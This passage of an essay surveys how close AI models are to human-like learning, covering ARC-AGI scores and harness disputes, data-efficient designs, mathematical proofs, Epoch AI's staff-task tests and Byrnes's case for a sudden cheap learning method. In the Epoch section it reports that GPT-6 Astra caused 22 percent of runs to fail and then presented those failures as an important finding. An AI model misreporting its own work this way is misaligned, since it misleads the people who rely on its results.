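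*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) presents the simplified version and also gives the scores for URM. The simplified version passed TRM's best result after 50 to 60 percent as much training. URM doubled the score on ARC-AGI-2 but trained for twice as many rounds.

These networks need little data, around a thousand puzzles and no text, but they need far more practice time than a person does. A person sees each example pair once and needs seconds or minutes, whereas TRM made 100,000 passes through its training puzzles, which took about three days on four powerful processors. The scores don't establish that the networks reason. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) points out that fairly shallow image-processing networks can also solve a large share of ARC-AGI-1, and that this leaves open what kind of reasoning each puzzle requires.

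AlexNot, a program without any neural network, also does better than TRM on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for the shortest program that reproduces the example pairs, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public test puzzles with 30 seconds of ordinary processor time each. AlexNot doesn't have to learn what an object is, because its creators wrote pattern-matchers for such basic ideas, much as evolution may have given infants some knowledge in advance.

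### What won the 2026 contest

The annual ARC Prize contest is a good way to compare designs because every entry runs on the same hardware. Each entry gets twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles. That averages three minutes per puzzle, less than people take.

In 2025 the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03 percent. It took a pretrained language model with 4 billion parameters, trained it on millions of puzzle variants, and then trained it again on each test puzzle. The second-place entry scored 16.53 percent with a masked diffusion model, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Models of this type also did well in BabyLM.

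Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in the results of December 4, 2026, and that three other teams also passed the 85 percent needed for the Grand Prize. The top score had almost quadrupled in a year on the same kind of hardware.

Faisal does not say what model Chen's system uses, but other leading entries relied heavily on pretraining. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the contest's public leaderboard. The system runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with well over 100 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. Several copies of the model independently write programs for the puzzle's rule and test them on the example pairs, and another copy inspects and revises their solutions. Frieder attributes the result to many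 complementary choices rather than one breakthrough, but the system still depends on a model that has already learned to program.

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, provide the best evidence on what produced the gains, because they ran three pretrained models within the contest's limits:

- A 4-billion-parameter model from the NVARC team, trained further on real puzzles, averaged 33.06 percent.
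- A general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters reached 44.03 percent.
- The model that Frieder used reached 56.67 percent.

Nguyen and Trinh also generated 95,993 artificial puzzles from 12,000 rules, but adding them to the smallest model's training worked no better than training on real puzzles alone. The 27-billion-parameter model's score rose from 26.81 to 44.03 percent, mostly because they changed how they allocated its twelve hours. For example, it started a long first attempt at every puzzle before starting any second attempt. Extra ARC training helped less than using a stronger general model and allocating its time better.

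The small designs have improved too. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the same leaderboard as Frieder's entry. If the two sets of hidden puzzles are equally hard, that score would have beaten the 2025 winner, which had about fifty times as many parameters. But it is still more than 50 points behind Frieder's system. Combining methods has not closed the gap either. AlexNot and NVARC's 2025 system together scored 31.53 percent.

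The large models may have practised for the test, which is one reason to be cautious about their results. ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to cells by their correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although its prompt gave only numbers and did not mention ARC. ARC Prize suspects that the developers of leading models, deliberately or not, trained them on so many similar puzzles that the hidden ones were no longer really new. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles and learn from the solutions a program has checked. A model trained that way could do very well on ARC-AGI-2 and still be slow to learn an unfamiliar kind of rule.

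### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 partly to make such practice less useful. It replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Luck doesn't help much either, because the designers checked that a million random actions would not pass any level after the first.

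According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a program scores each level by comparing the number of actions the system took with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system scores 100 percent if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. Only actions in the game count, so a system may think for as long as its developer will pay for. The score therefore measures how much experience of a new game the system needs, which comes much closer to measuring human-like learning than an exam score does.

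A typical player does worse than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent. Many people therefore use more actions than the baseline or stop before the last level. A model that scores 50 percent is about as good as the average tester.

The next table gives scores for ARC-AGI-3 only. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own and is the same for every company. A provider adapter uses the company's own system for carrying a model's reasoning from one move to the next.

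| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.51% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

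ARC-AGI-1 challenged AI for about five years, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to near-perfect in less than six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the board and plan its moves.

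Smaller pretrained models have also made progress here. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest, which requires entries to run offline, with a score of 72.56 percent. When ARC Prize described the three leading entries at the end of June, Tufa Labs was already first, and all three used open pretrained models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. The Tufa Labs entry treated each game as a programming problem and explored it by writing Python. Its developers found that the model did worse with their hand-built tools than when it improvised.

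Frieder's entry scored 75.56 percent on that contest's public leaderboard without adjusting any parameters on the test games. Its agents try a few actions at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files they can read later. Everything they learn about a new game is stored in the prompt and those files.

Patel objects that a pretrained model should be able to learn a new skill from as few examples as an educated adult. These results show that the best models now can in these games. Whether that counts as human-like learning depends on whether prior experience is included. The models and human players are about equal if we count only what they learn from during the games, but the models have had vastly more experience if we also count pretraining and childhood.

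ARC Prize does not call Astra's result AGI. The games are small, they have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. People also learn tasks with none of these features, such as calming an angry customer. Developers may have trained newer models on similar games since March. The hidden games guard against memorising particular levels, but they can't show whether a model has become better at learning in general or only at this sort of game.

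### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

GPT-6 Astra got both scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, with the same parameters. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about what such a gap means, and their disagreement began with an earlier model.

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent, although it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI looked at its attempts and blamed two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest part of the history, including Sol's first observations of the game, when the history exceeded 175,000 characters.

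OpenAI changed both settings by using its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning and used compaction to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol scored 38.3 percent, up from 13.3, and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI concluded that the low score had reflected the settings more than the model. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and offers customers that setting, so in its view a test without it measures a setup no customer would use.

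ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness because it makes weaknesses easier to see and treats every company alike. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in response, still ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports them and their cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores.

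OpenAI has the better argument if the question is whether a machine can learn a game as quickly as a person. Human testers remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a fair comparison would let the model keep its reasoning too. ARC Prize's harness is more useful for comparing companies. By September it let a model carry forward any notes it chose to write, so it also tests note-taking, a skill an assistant will need when it works on a project for months. A model with good notes should lose little when its private reasoning disappears, and Claude Fable 5.2's score of 81.2 percent suggests that some models have become good at this.

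More thinking also helped Astra's score much more in the standard harness than with the provider adapter. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum lifted its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent and cut the cost of the test from about $48,000 to $26,000, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4 percent at every setting from medium upwards, for $17,000 to $19,000. A human brain is still far cheaper to run, using less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game by ARC Prize's estimate.

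Other harnesses go further than keeping the model's own thoughts:

- *PRO-LONG* (2026) gives a coding agent a complete record of the game, which it can search by writing programs. This added 18 points over the same agent without the record.
- Zeng and colleagues' Schema has the model write the game's rules as a program, test it against everything seen so far, and plan moves inside it. It scored 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.
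- NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30 to 100 percent with its agent system, AVO.

When Schema's first model scored below 80 on a game, a stronger model tried it again, and the better result counted toward Schema's score. Schema also includes instructions for how to discover rules, so people supplied part of the method. PRO-LONG provides much less of the method, since its main addition is a searchable memory.

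With PRO-LONG, the older model GPT-5.5 scored 41.2 percent. It had scored 0.43 percent on the hidden games in the standard harness, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports. Claude Opus 4.6, released a month before ARC-AGI-3, reached 42.4 percent with PRO-LONG. The two GPT-5.5 scores may come from different games, and the hidden games are harder, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of 40 points. Much of the ability to learn these games probably existed when the test came out, even though almost every model was failing it. The rise from 0.51 percent in March to 99.9 percent in September therefore exaggerates how quickly the models themselves improved. A very low score on a new test also doesn't necessarily mean that human-like performance is far away.

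### Three other designs that learn from little data

The ARC tests use no language. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, published by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni in 2023, uses made-up words to test whether a network can combine familiar parts in new ways. A person who learns that "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue circle and "lug fep" means three blue circles can guess at once that "dax fep" means three red circles. Critics had argued since the 1980s that neural networks cannot do this reliably.

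Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer with only about 1.4 million parameters but changed its training. Each training episode used a new miniature language. The network received some instructions with their meanings and had to work out the meanings of others. Made-up words such as "dax" meant something different in every episode, so the network had to learn how to infer meanings from the examples instead of memorising them. After 100,000 such episodes, it could interpret new instructions from 14 examples with about 82 percent accuracy. People given the same examples managed about 81 percent, and the network made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

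The network needed just 14 examples of the new language, but it had first practised on 100,000 other languages that worked in a similar way. This training took little compute because the network was small. People came to the experiment with no practice in such languages, though they did know a real one. The network also failed at kinds of generalisation it had not practised, such as producing outputs longer than any in its training. ARC Prize has the same worry about large models' practice on tasks like ARC, although Lake and Baroni trained their network this way openly and on purpose. Their experiment suggests that a network can learn through practice how to learn from few examples, but that this skill may not transfer very far.

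EfficientZero V2 starts with much less. It is given an Atari game's buttons and score, and it learns each game from scratch. One part of the network compresses the screen into a short description. Another predicts how an action will change that description and the score, and a third estimates which actions are promising and how many points will follow. Before each real move, the program searches through simulated sequences of moves and picks the best. It later searches old positions again with its improved network, so it learns from the same few moves more than once.

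After two hours of play, or 100,000 actions, EfficientZero V2's median score across 26 Atari games was about 1.3 times the human reference. In 2015, DeepMind's first well-known Atari program trained on about 38 days of play per game, more than 450 times as much. Data efficiency improved this much in nine years, though EfficientZero V2 has to run its networks many times for every real action. The method also depends on scoring points frequently. In ARC-AGI-3, the only sign of success is finishing a level, and even a million random actions are not enough to finish any level after the first. A program with 100,000 actions and no information about what a goal looks like would probably never start learning.

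Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, learned from Minecraft recordings that included the players' mouse movements and key presses. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next moments of video from the player's actions, which gave it a working simulation of Minecraft.
2. It learned to copy what the players did, and to recognise when they had completed a task such as chopping wood.
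3. It practised those tasks inside its own simulation with reinforcement learning.

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in the right order. Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it after learning only from recordings, but it succeeded in only 0.7 percent of its hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needs before the diamond, in 29 percent. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of video, about a hundredth of what an earlier OpenAI system used. That is still equivalent to playing 16 hours a day for more than five months, and most people who played that much would find diamonds routinely. Dreamer 4 also needed a lot of computing power. It has 2 billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained it on at least 256 of Google's specialised AI chips.

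EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 store what they learn about a game in their parameters, which takes thousands of actions or hours of video. GPT-6 Astra describes a new game in a few lines of text and can change a line as soon as a move goes wrong. It can do this only because it learned about walls, keys and moving objects, and how to write rules down, during pretraining. None of the small systems does this yet. A data-efficient design that could do it after a childhood's worth of experience would be a far bigger advance than a higher score on any ARC test.

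## How close are the strongest models to human language and reasoning?

The strongest models now write fluent English and have solved mathematical problems that no one had solved before, but they fall short at a lot of ordinary professional work. GPT-6 Astra learned the small games of ARC-AGI-3 as efficiently as people do, and it does research calculations in physics almost without error. When Epoch AI gave it tasks that Epoch's own staff do, however, none of its work was good enough to use without revision.

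### Grammar and thought

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) divides the ability to use language into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is what a person needs to produce and understand a particular language. It covers sounds, word forms, sentence structure and word meanings, including constructions that follow no general rule. Functional competence is what a person needs to do things with language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) divides functional competence into formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning.

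A reader needs only formal competence to see that "Ana put the ice cream in her bag and walked home for two hours in July" is grammatical, but needs functional competence to conclude that the ice cream melted in her bag.

The distinction comes partly from research on people with aphasia, who have lost some of their language ability through brain damage. As *Large Language Models* (2023) notes, these people may still be able to compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking. Early language models seemed to have the opposite problem, with fluent grammar but poor reasoning.

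*Dancing with Deer* (2025) concludes that models excel at formal competence but that even the largest lack robust functional competence. It argues that people acquire part of their functional competence by using language throughout their lives, with a body and among other people.

Tenenbaum gives examples of uneven functional competence. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 performed as well as the top 0.1 percent of high school students on the AIME, a very hard American mathematics contest, but it could not play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME but less than 75 percent on a contest for third and fourth graders.

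Failures as simple as these seem to matter less now. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (November 2026) considered whether Claude Fable 5.2 was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He answered "almost", and wrote that the remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer about simple errors or invented facts. This is one experienced user's impression, and his standard leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

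Progress has also been uneven across the four parts of functional competence. Models have improved most in formal reasoning, as this year's mathematical proofs show, and their world knowledge is far broader than any person's. The ARC games suggest that they can keep track of an unfamiliar situation, at least a small one with fixed rules. There is less evidence about social reasoning, and passing as a person in five minutes of small talk requires little of it.

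Rothschild doubts that language and thought are as separate as this scheme implies. He argued in 2024 that the only AI systems able to reason across many subjects were those trained extensively on language. He attributes this to language leaving out most of the detail that makes prediction difficult. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while the whole of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. If he is right, training on text teaches a model to talk and also gives it a compact medium to reason in. The success of reasoning models, which write out their intermediate steps, fits this idea well. Their success doesn't settle how people think, which Rothschild leaves open.

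### Do models read as people do?

A model can also resemble people in how it processes a sentence. People slow down at words they don't expect, and a model that resembles them should have high surprisal (its loss on a single word) at the same words.

Tenenbaum reports that Evelina Fedorenko, Roger Levy and their research groups at MIT found that even the small model GPT-2 predicts the extra time people take to process a sentence with a surprising twist. It also predicts brain responses specific to language.

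As a model becomes stronger and more useful, it can become less like a human reader, because it may predict the next word too well. For example, a model trained on thousands of copies of a famous speech may give almost every word a probability close to one, whereas someone reading the speech for the first time still slows down at the unusual words.

Much of this evidence concerns English, which has more written text than any other language. *Dancing with Deer* points out that functional skills can stay the same across languages, as they do in a bilingual person, while formal rules have to be learned for each one. A model might therefore reason roughly as well in a language with little written text as it does in English, but make more mistakes in grammar and wording.

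The BabyLM results suggest that this problem could be large, since models trained on even 100 million words of English still did worse than people on grammar. If another language is about as hard to learn, and people have written only a few million words in it, a model that learned from those words alone would fall well short of a native speaker. In practice, the model could also learn from related languages or use a grammar book in its prompt. Children who grow up with the language don't have this problem, because they hear tens of millions of words that nobody writes down. So human-like performance may depend on human-like learning much more for these languages than for English.

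### Proofs and calculations

The clearest evidence of strong reasoning comes from mathematics, where a computer can check every step. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, concerns the zeta function. When s is greater than 1, the function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians have extended the Riemann zeta function to complex numbers s, which have a real part and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing.

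Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines in the programming language Lean, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Lean confirms that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. The independent mathematicians who confirmed the proof ran it through several checking programs.

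TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that people cannot read the proof, and Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper with it. Mathematicians normally expect a proof to explain why a theorem is true as well as establish that it is. The result is beyond what any person had achieved, but by that standard the form of the reasoning is not very human. We also can't tell from the proof what Claude would have done alone, because a professional mathematician worked with Claude.

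Other results depended less on human expertise. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists several important open problems that AI agents have solved, sometimes when prompted by people with no formal mathematical expertise. One is the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether the equations for the flow of a fluid such as water always have smooth solutions. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that they don't, because a flow that starts out smooth can blow up in finite time.

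Another is a conjecture about percolation on an endless grid, where each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability. An infinite connected cluster of points appears above some critical probability but not below it. Agents proved that there is none exactly at the critical value, in every dimension from two upwards.

Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether agents could do the more routine calculations in theoretical physics. They asked specialists for 50 research problems whose answers nobody had published. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem they had recently solved, so that the old answer no longer applied. A world expert could typically solve one of the problems in a day or less, but a physicist from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

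In one problem, a fluid flows over a flat plate, and the agent has to find the size of the main disturbances at a certain height. To do this, it has to set up a simulation, solve the flow equations numerically, extract the velocities at that height and measure the pattern. As in the other problems, the answer is very hard to guess and the agent gets no hints.

Each agent tried the whole set once with web search and once without.

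| Model | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. It failed on only one problem, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produces it. No other model solved that problem either. Several of Astra's other answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists then found mistakes in their own solutions. Because each agent had only one run, a difference of three problems between the top two could be luck.

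Many of the problems rely on detailed formulas from published papers, which a person would have to look up. The models mostly didn't need to when tested without web search, so they must have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. The models' breadth comes from training on far more text than a person could ever read, so it is a good example of AI matching or exceeding human performance without learning the way humans do.

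Calculation is also a late step in physics. Someone first has to build a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. When a problem proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say current agents are not good at this, and that the new problems agents suggest focus on details a physicist would find dull. These weaknesses may help explain why agents hadn't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics on their own, though the evidence for them is the researchers' impressions from their own work and conversations, not measurements.

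Models can fall short of the best people even at tasks with a clear measure of success. In the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards and makes a long series of decisions, and each attempt ends in a win or a loss. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game at its basic difficulty to winning over 90 percent of attempts. At the hardest difficulty, the model Astra won 17 percent, while top players win an estimated 85 percent. Astra won 35 percent at the hardest level of the game's sequel, but that level is easier, and top players win about 95 percent there.

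### Work that someone has to judge

Few jobs produce an answer that a program can mark as right or wrong. Epoch AI therefore tested models on work its own employees do. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centres
- the design of research projects

Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Staff then graded the result against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI.

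*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with averages of 65 percent, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models were better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of its runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

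Hong tested six newer models in November and found that none met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

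A strict standard tends to produce results like an average of 82 percent with no task passed. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 82 percent chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 in about one attempt in 50. At 95 percent it succeeds about one time in three, and at 99 percent about four times in five. Real requirements are not independent, and the hardest ones may need an ability the model lacks. Still, a model could improve steadily for a long time without producing usable work, and then produce a lot of it quite quickly.

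The count of zero also depends on which tasks Epoch included. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unable to do the job. People also rarely meet an employer's standard without help, because colleagues normally comment on a draft. A fairer comparison would give a new employee one attempt and no feedback, or let the models respond to comments.

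The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Researchers at the company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. The projects include animating a product in 3D, transcribing music, programming a web game and formatting a research paper (The Lowdown Blog, 2026). An AI system's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

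The best system scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The top score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, on work that a program cannot simply grade. The best model still fails to match the professional on almost three projects in five.

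A freelance project is also easier to automate than a job, because the client has already decided what the work should be and written it down, and the freelancer usually doesn't need to know much about the client's organisation. Epoch's tasks require more of that knowledge, which may be one reason models do so badly on them.

### Why are the abilities so uneven?

Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the required standard on more and more tasks as it improves, with a much larger economic effect when it does. On this view, AI is only lagging on open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence for it, and the chart-making task is a small example of AI reaching the standard. Anthropic's best score also rose by 17 points in the few weeks between Epoch's October and November tests, which supports this view if the tasks were similar enough to compare.

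GPT-6.2 Astra complicates that view. It roughly ties with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of test scores, but on the staff tasks it scored 17 points lower than Fable 5.2 and no higher than its predecessor did in October. Progress on standard tests evidently doesn't automatically bring the same progress in open-ended work. Something about how a company trains its models must matter too.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further and see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. One plausible reason for the growing gap is that reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks. Newsroom America notes that it is also harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm,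 as in choosing a new research direction.

But one set of rejected papers can show only that a gap exists, and can't show whether it is growing. Even two measurements could mislead, because the gap in percentage points can widen while open-ended work stays the same length of time behind. Suppose scores on checkable tasks rise from 5 to 27, 73 and 95 percent in successive years, and scores on open-ended tasks follow the same path a year later. The gap is 22 points in the second year, 46 in the third and 22 again in the fourth, although the delay is always one year. A better test of the claim is whether the delay is getting longer. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it may not be getting longer for freelance work.

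Tenenbaum, who prefers "growing up" to "scaling up", thinks the unevenness comes from the way models learn. He isn't surprised when a system that only looks for patterns in data needs carefully chosen examples, or performs unpredictably on anything unlike them.

Epoch's graphic design task partly supports his view. The model had plenty of examples of the style Epoch wanted, and a new designer would learn from such examples. Hong and colleagues list picking up patterns from examples among the things models did worse at. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against his view, since the best models learned those games from very little experience. But a game responds to every move, so a model can test a guess and correct it at once, whereas a folder of old charts provides no feedback on a new one.

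Slow learning and a temporary delay could both be part of the explanation. With enough examples and graders, developers can probably train models to do common kinds of open-ended work one at a time, such as animation or market research. That would raise scores on the Remote Labor Index further without making the models better learners, and it would help them much less with following a single organisation's unwritten standards.

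## Could a new learning method arrive suddenly?

Training models for one kind of work at a time would probably bring gradual progress, but a method that let models learn from as little experience as a person needs could bring progress in many jobs at once. Such a method could come from a researcher with a new idea, or from AI systems that do much of the research themselves.

### Byrnes's case for a cheap discovery

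Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has worked out yet, and that AI built on it would be far more capable than language models.

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly the same six layers, and he thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it knows. Even if he is wrong about that, the instructions for the whole brain fit into a small genome, and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Humans used that one brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, although it evolved for none of them.

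Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. Imitation helped them progress quickly at first, but he expects it to limit them to roughly what people already know unless developers add huge amounts of computation and engineering. His test for human-like intelligence is whether a system can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, which he expects language models will never do.

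Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch and run it at human speed. In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he estimated that the brain needs at most 10^14 operations per second. An RTX 4090 card manages about 8.3 × 10^13. He also argues that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses would instead take 100 terabytes.

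Training is harder to fit onto one gaming card. Byrnes expects it to take a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22, and the card would need more than seven years at full speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a type of data-centre chip, and to finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s perform about 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about 23 days. They cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which many groups could afford. In an older essay, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes was more cautious and called a training cost below $10 million plausible, meaning more than 25 percent likely.

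Developers could use a low-cost method on existing hardware. They would not have to build new data centres between discovering it and using it, so outsiders would see no construction beforehand.

Byrnes also expects the new method to need little further research. A system that doesn't imitate people gets no head start from their writing, so for a long time it would be worse than language models and attract little money. AlphaZero also started out playing badly, and it took little extra work to get from skilled to superhuman play. Byrnes guesses that the new method would need 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. By his account, the *AI 2027* scenario allows millions of person-years for the same progress. He put the arrival date "probably" 5 to 25 years away, between 2030 and 2050.

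### Would it really be sudden and cheap?

Byrnes argues that such a method could exist even though nobody has found it yet. He points to inventions that came late for no clear reason, such as wheels on suitcases, and to the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. He adds that a problem can be very hard to solve and still have a short, elegant solution.

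That example now supports him only in part. Seventeen months later Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis, so a famous problem was solved with little warning. But their proof is 17 million lines long, which gives no reason to hope that the missing idea is short. Claude's part in the proof also counts against another of his predictions, that language models would remain research tools like a programming library or a search engine.

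Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for a slower arrival in a comment on Byrnes's essay. Greenblatt expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, running on very large clusters and probably combined with language models. In this scenario, someone with far more chips would have used the same idea to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Greenblatt also thinks a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but making them good took many years of work.

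Greenblatt also reads the AlphaZero example differently, estimating that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a general system would need one and a half to two and a half years to cover the same range. Early versions of such a system might also need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. Closing that gap would take more than six years at the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues report for algorithms, although a new method might improve faster than an old one.

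These estimates depend on how much hardware the method needs when it first works. If it first works on ten chips, any large AI company could give it a thousand times more the next day and skip the wait. If it first takes a whole data centre, no company has a thousand times more to give it, and Greenblatt's slower course is more likely. Byrnes replies that a slow course requires a specific bottleneck that keeps an already impressive system from reaching superintelligence, and he can't think of one. He adds that researchers who get stuck could consult some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain.

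Known ways of training on less data usually take more computation, as the Slowrun contest's ensembles did. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, by Yang and colleagues (2025), has a model write new documents related to those it has read and then trains on both. This achieved up to about 60 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much distinct text, but generating the documents takes extra computation. A few methods save both data and computation. Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on patterns from simple grid simulations before showing it any text, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

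Byrnes's argument requires a method that uses a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and about as much language as a person hears. No method on record comes close, so small improvements to present methods are unlikely to produce one. The record is weaker evidence about a completely different method. The brain shows that such a method exists, but only on its own hardware. A synapse stores its strength where it does its work, whereas a graphics card has to fetch each number from memory first, so a method that runs efficiently on one may not do so on the other.

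### Earlier attempts to copy the cortex

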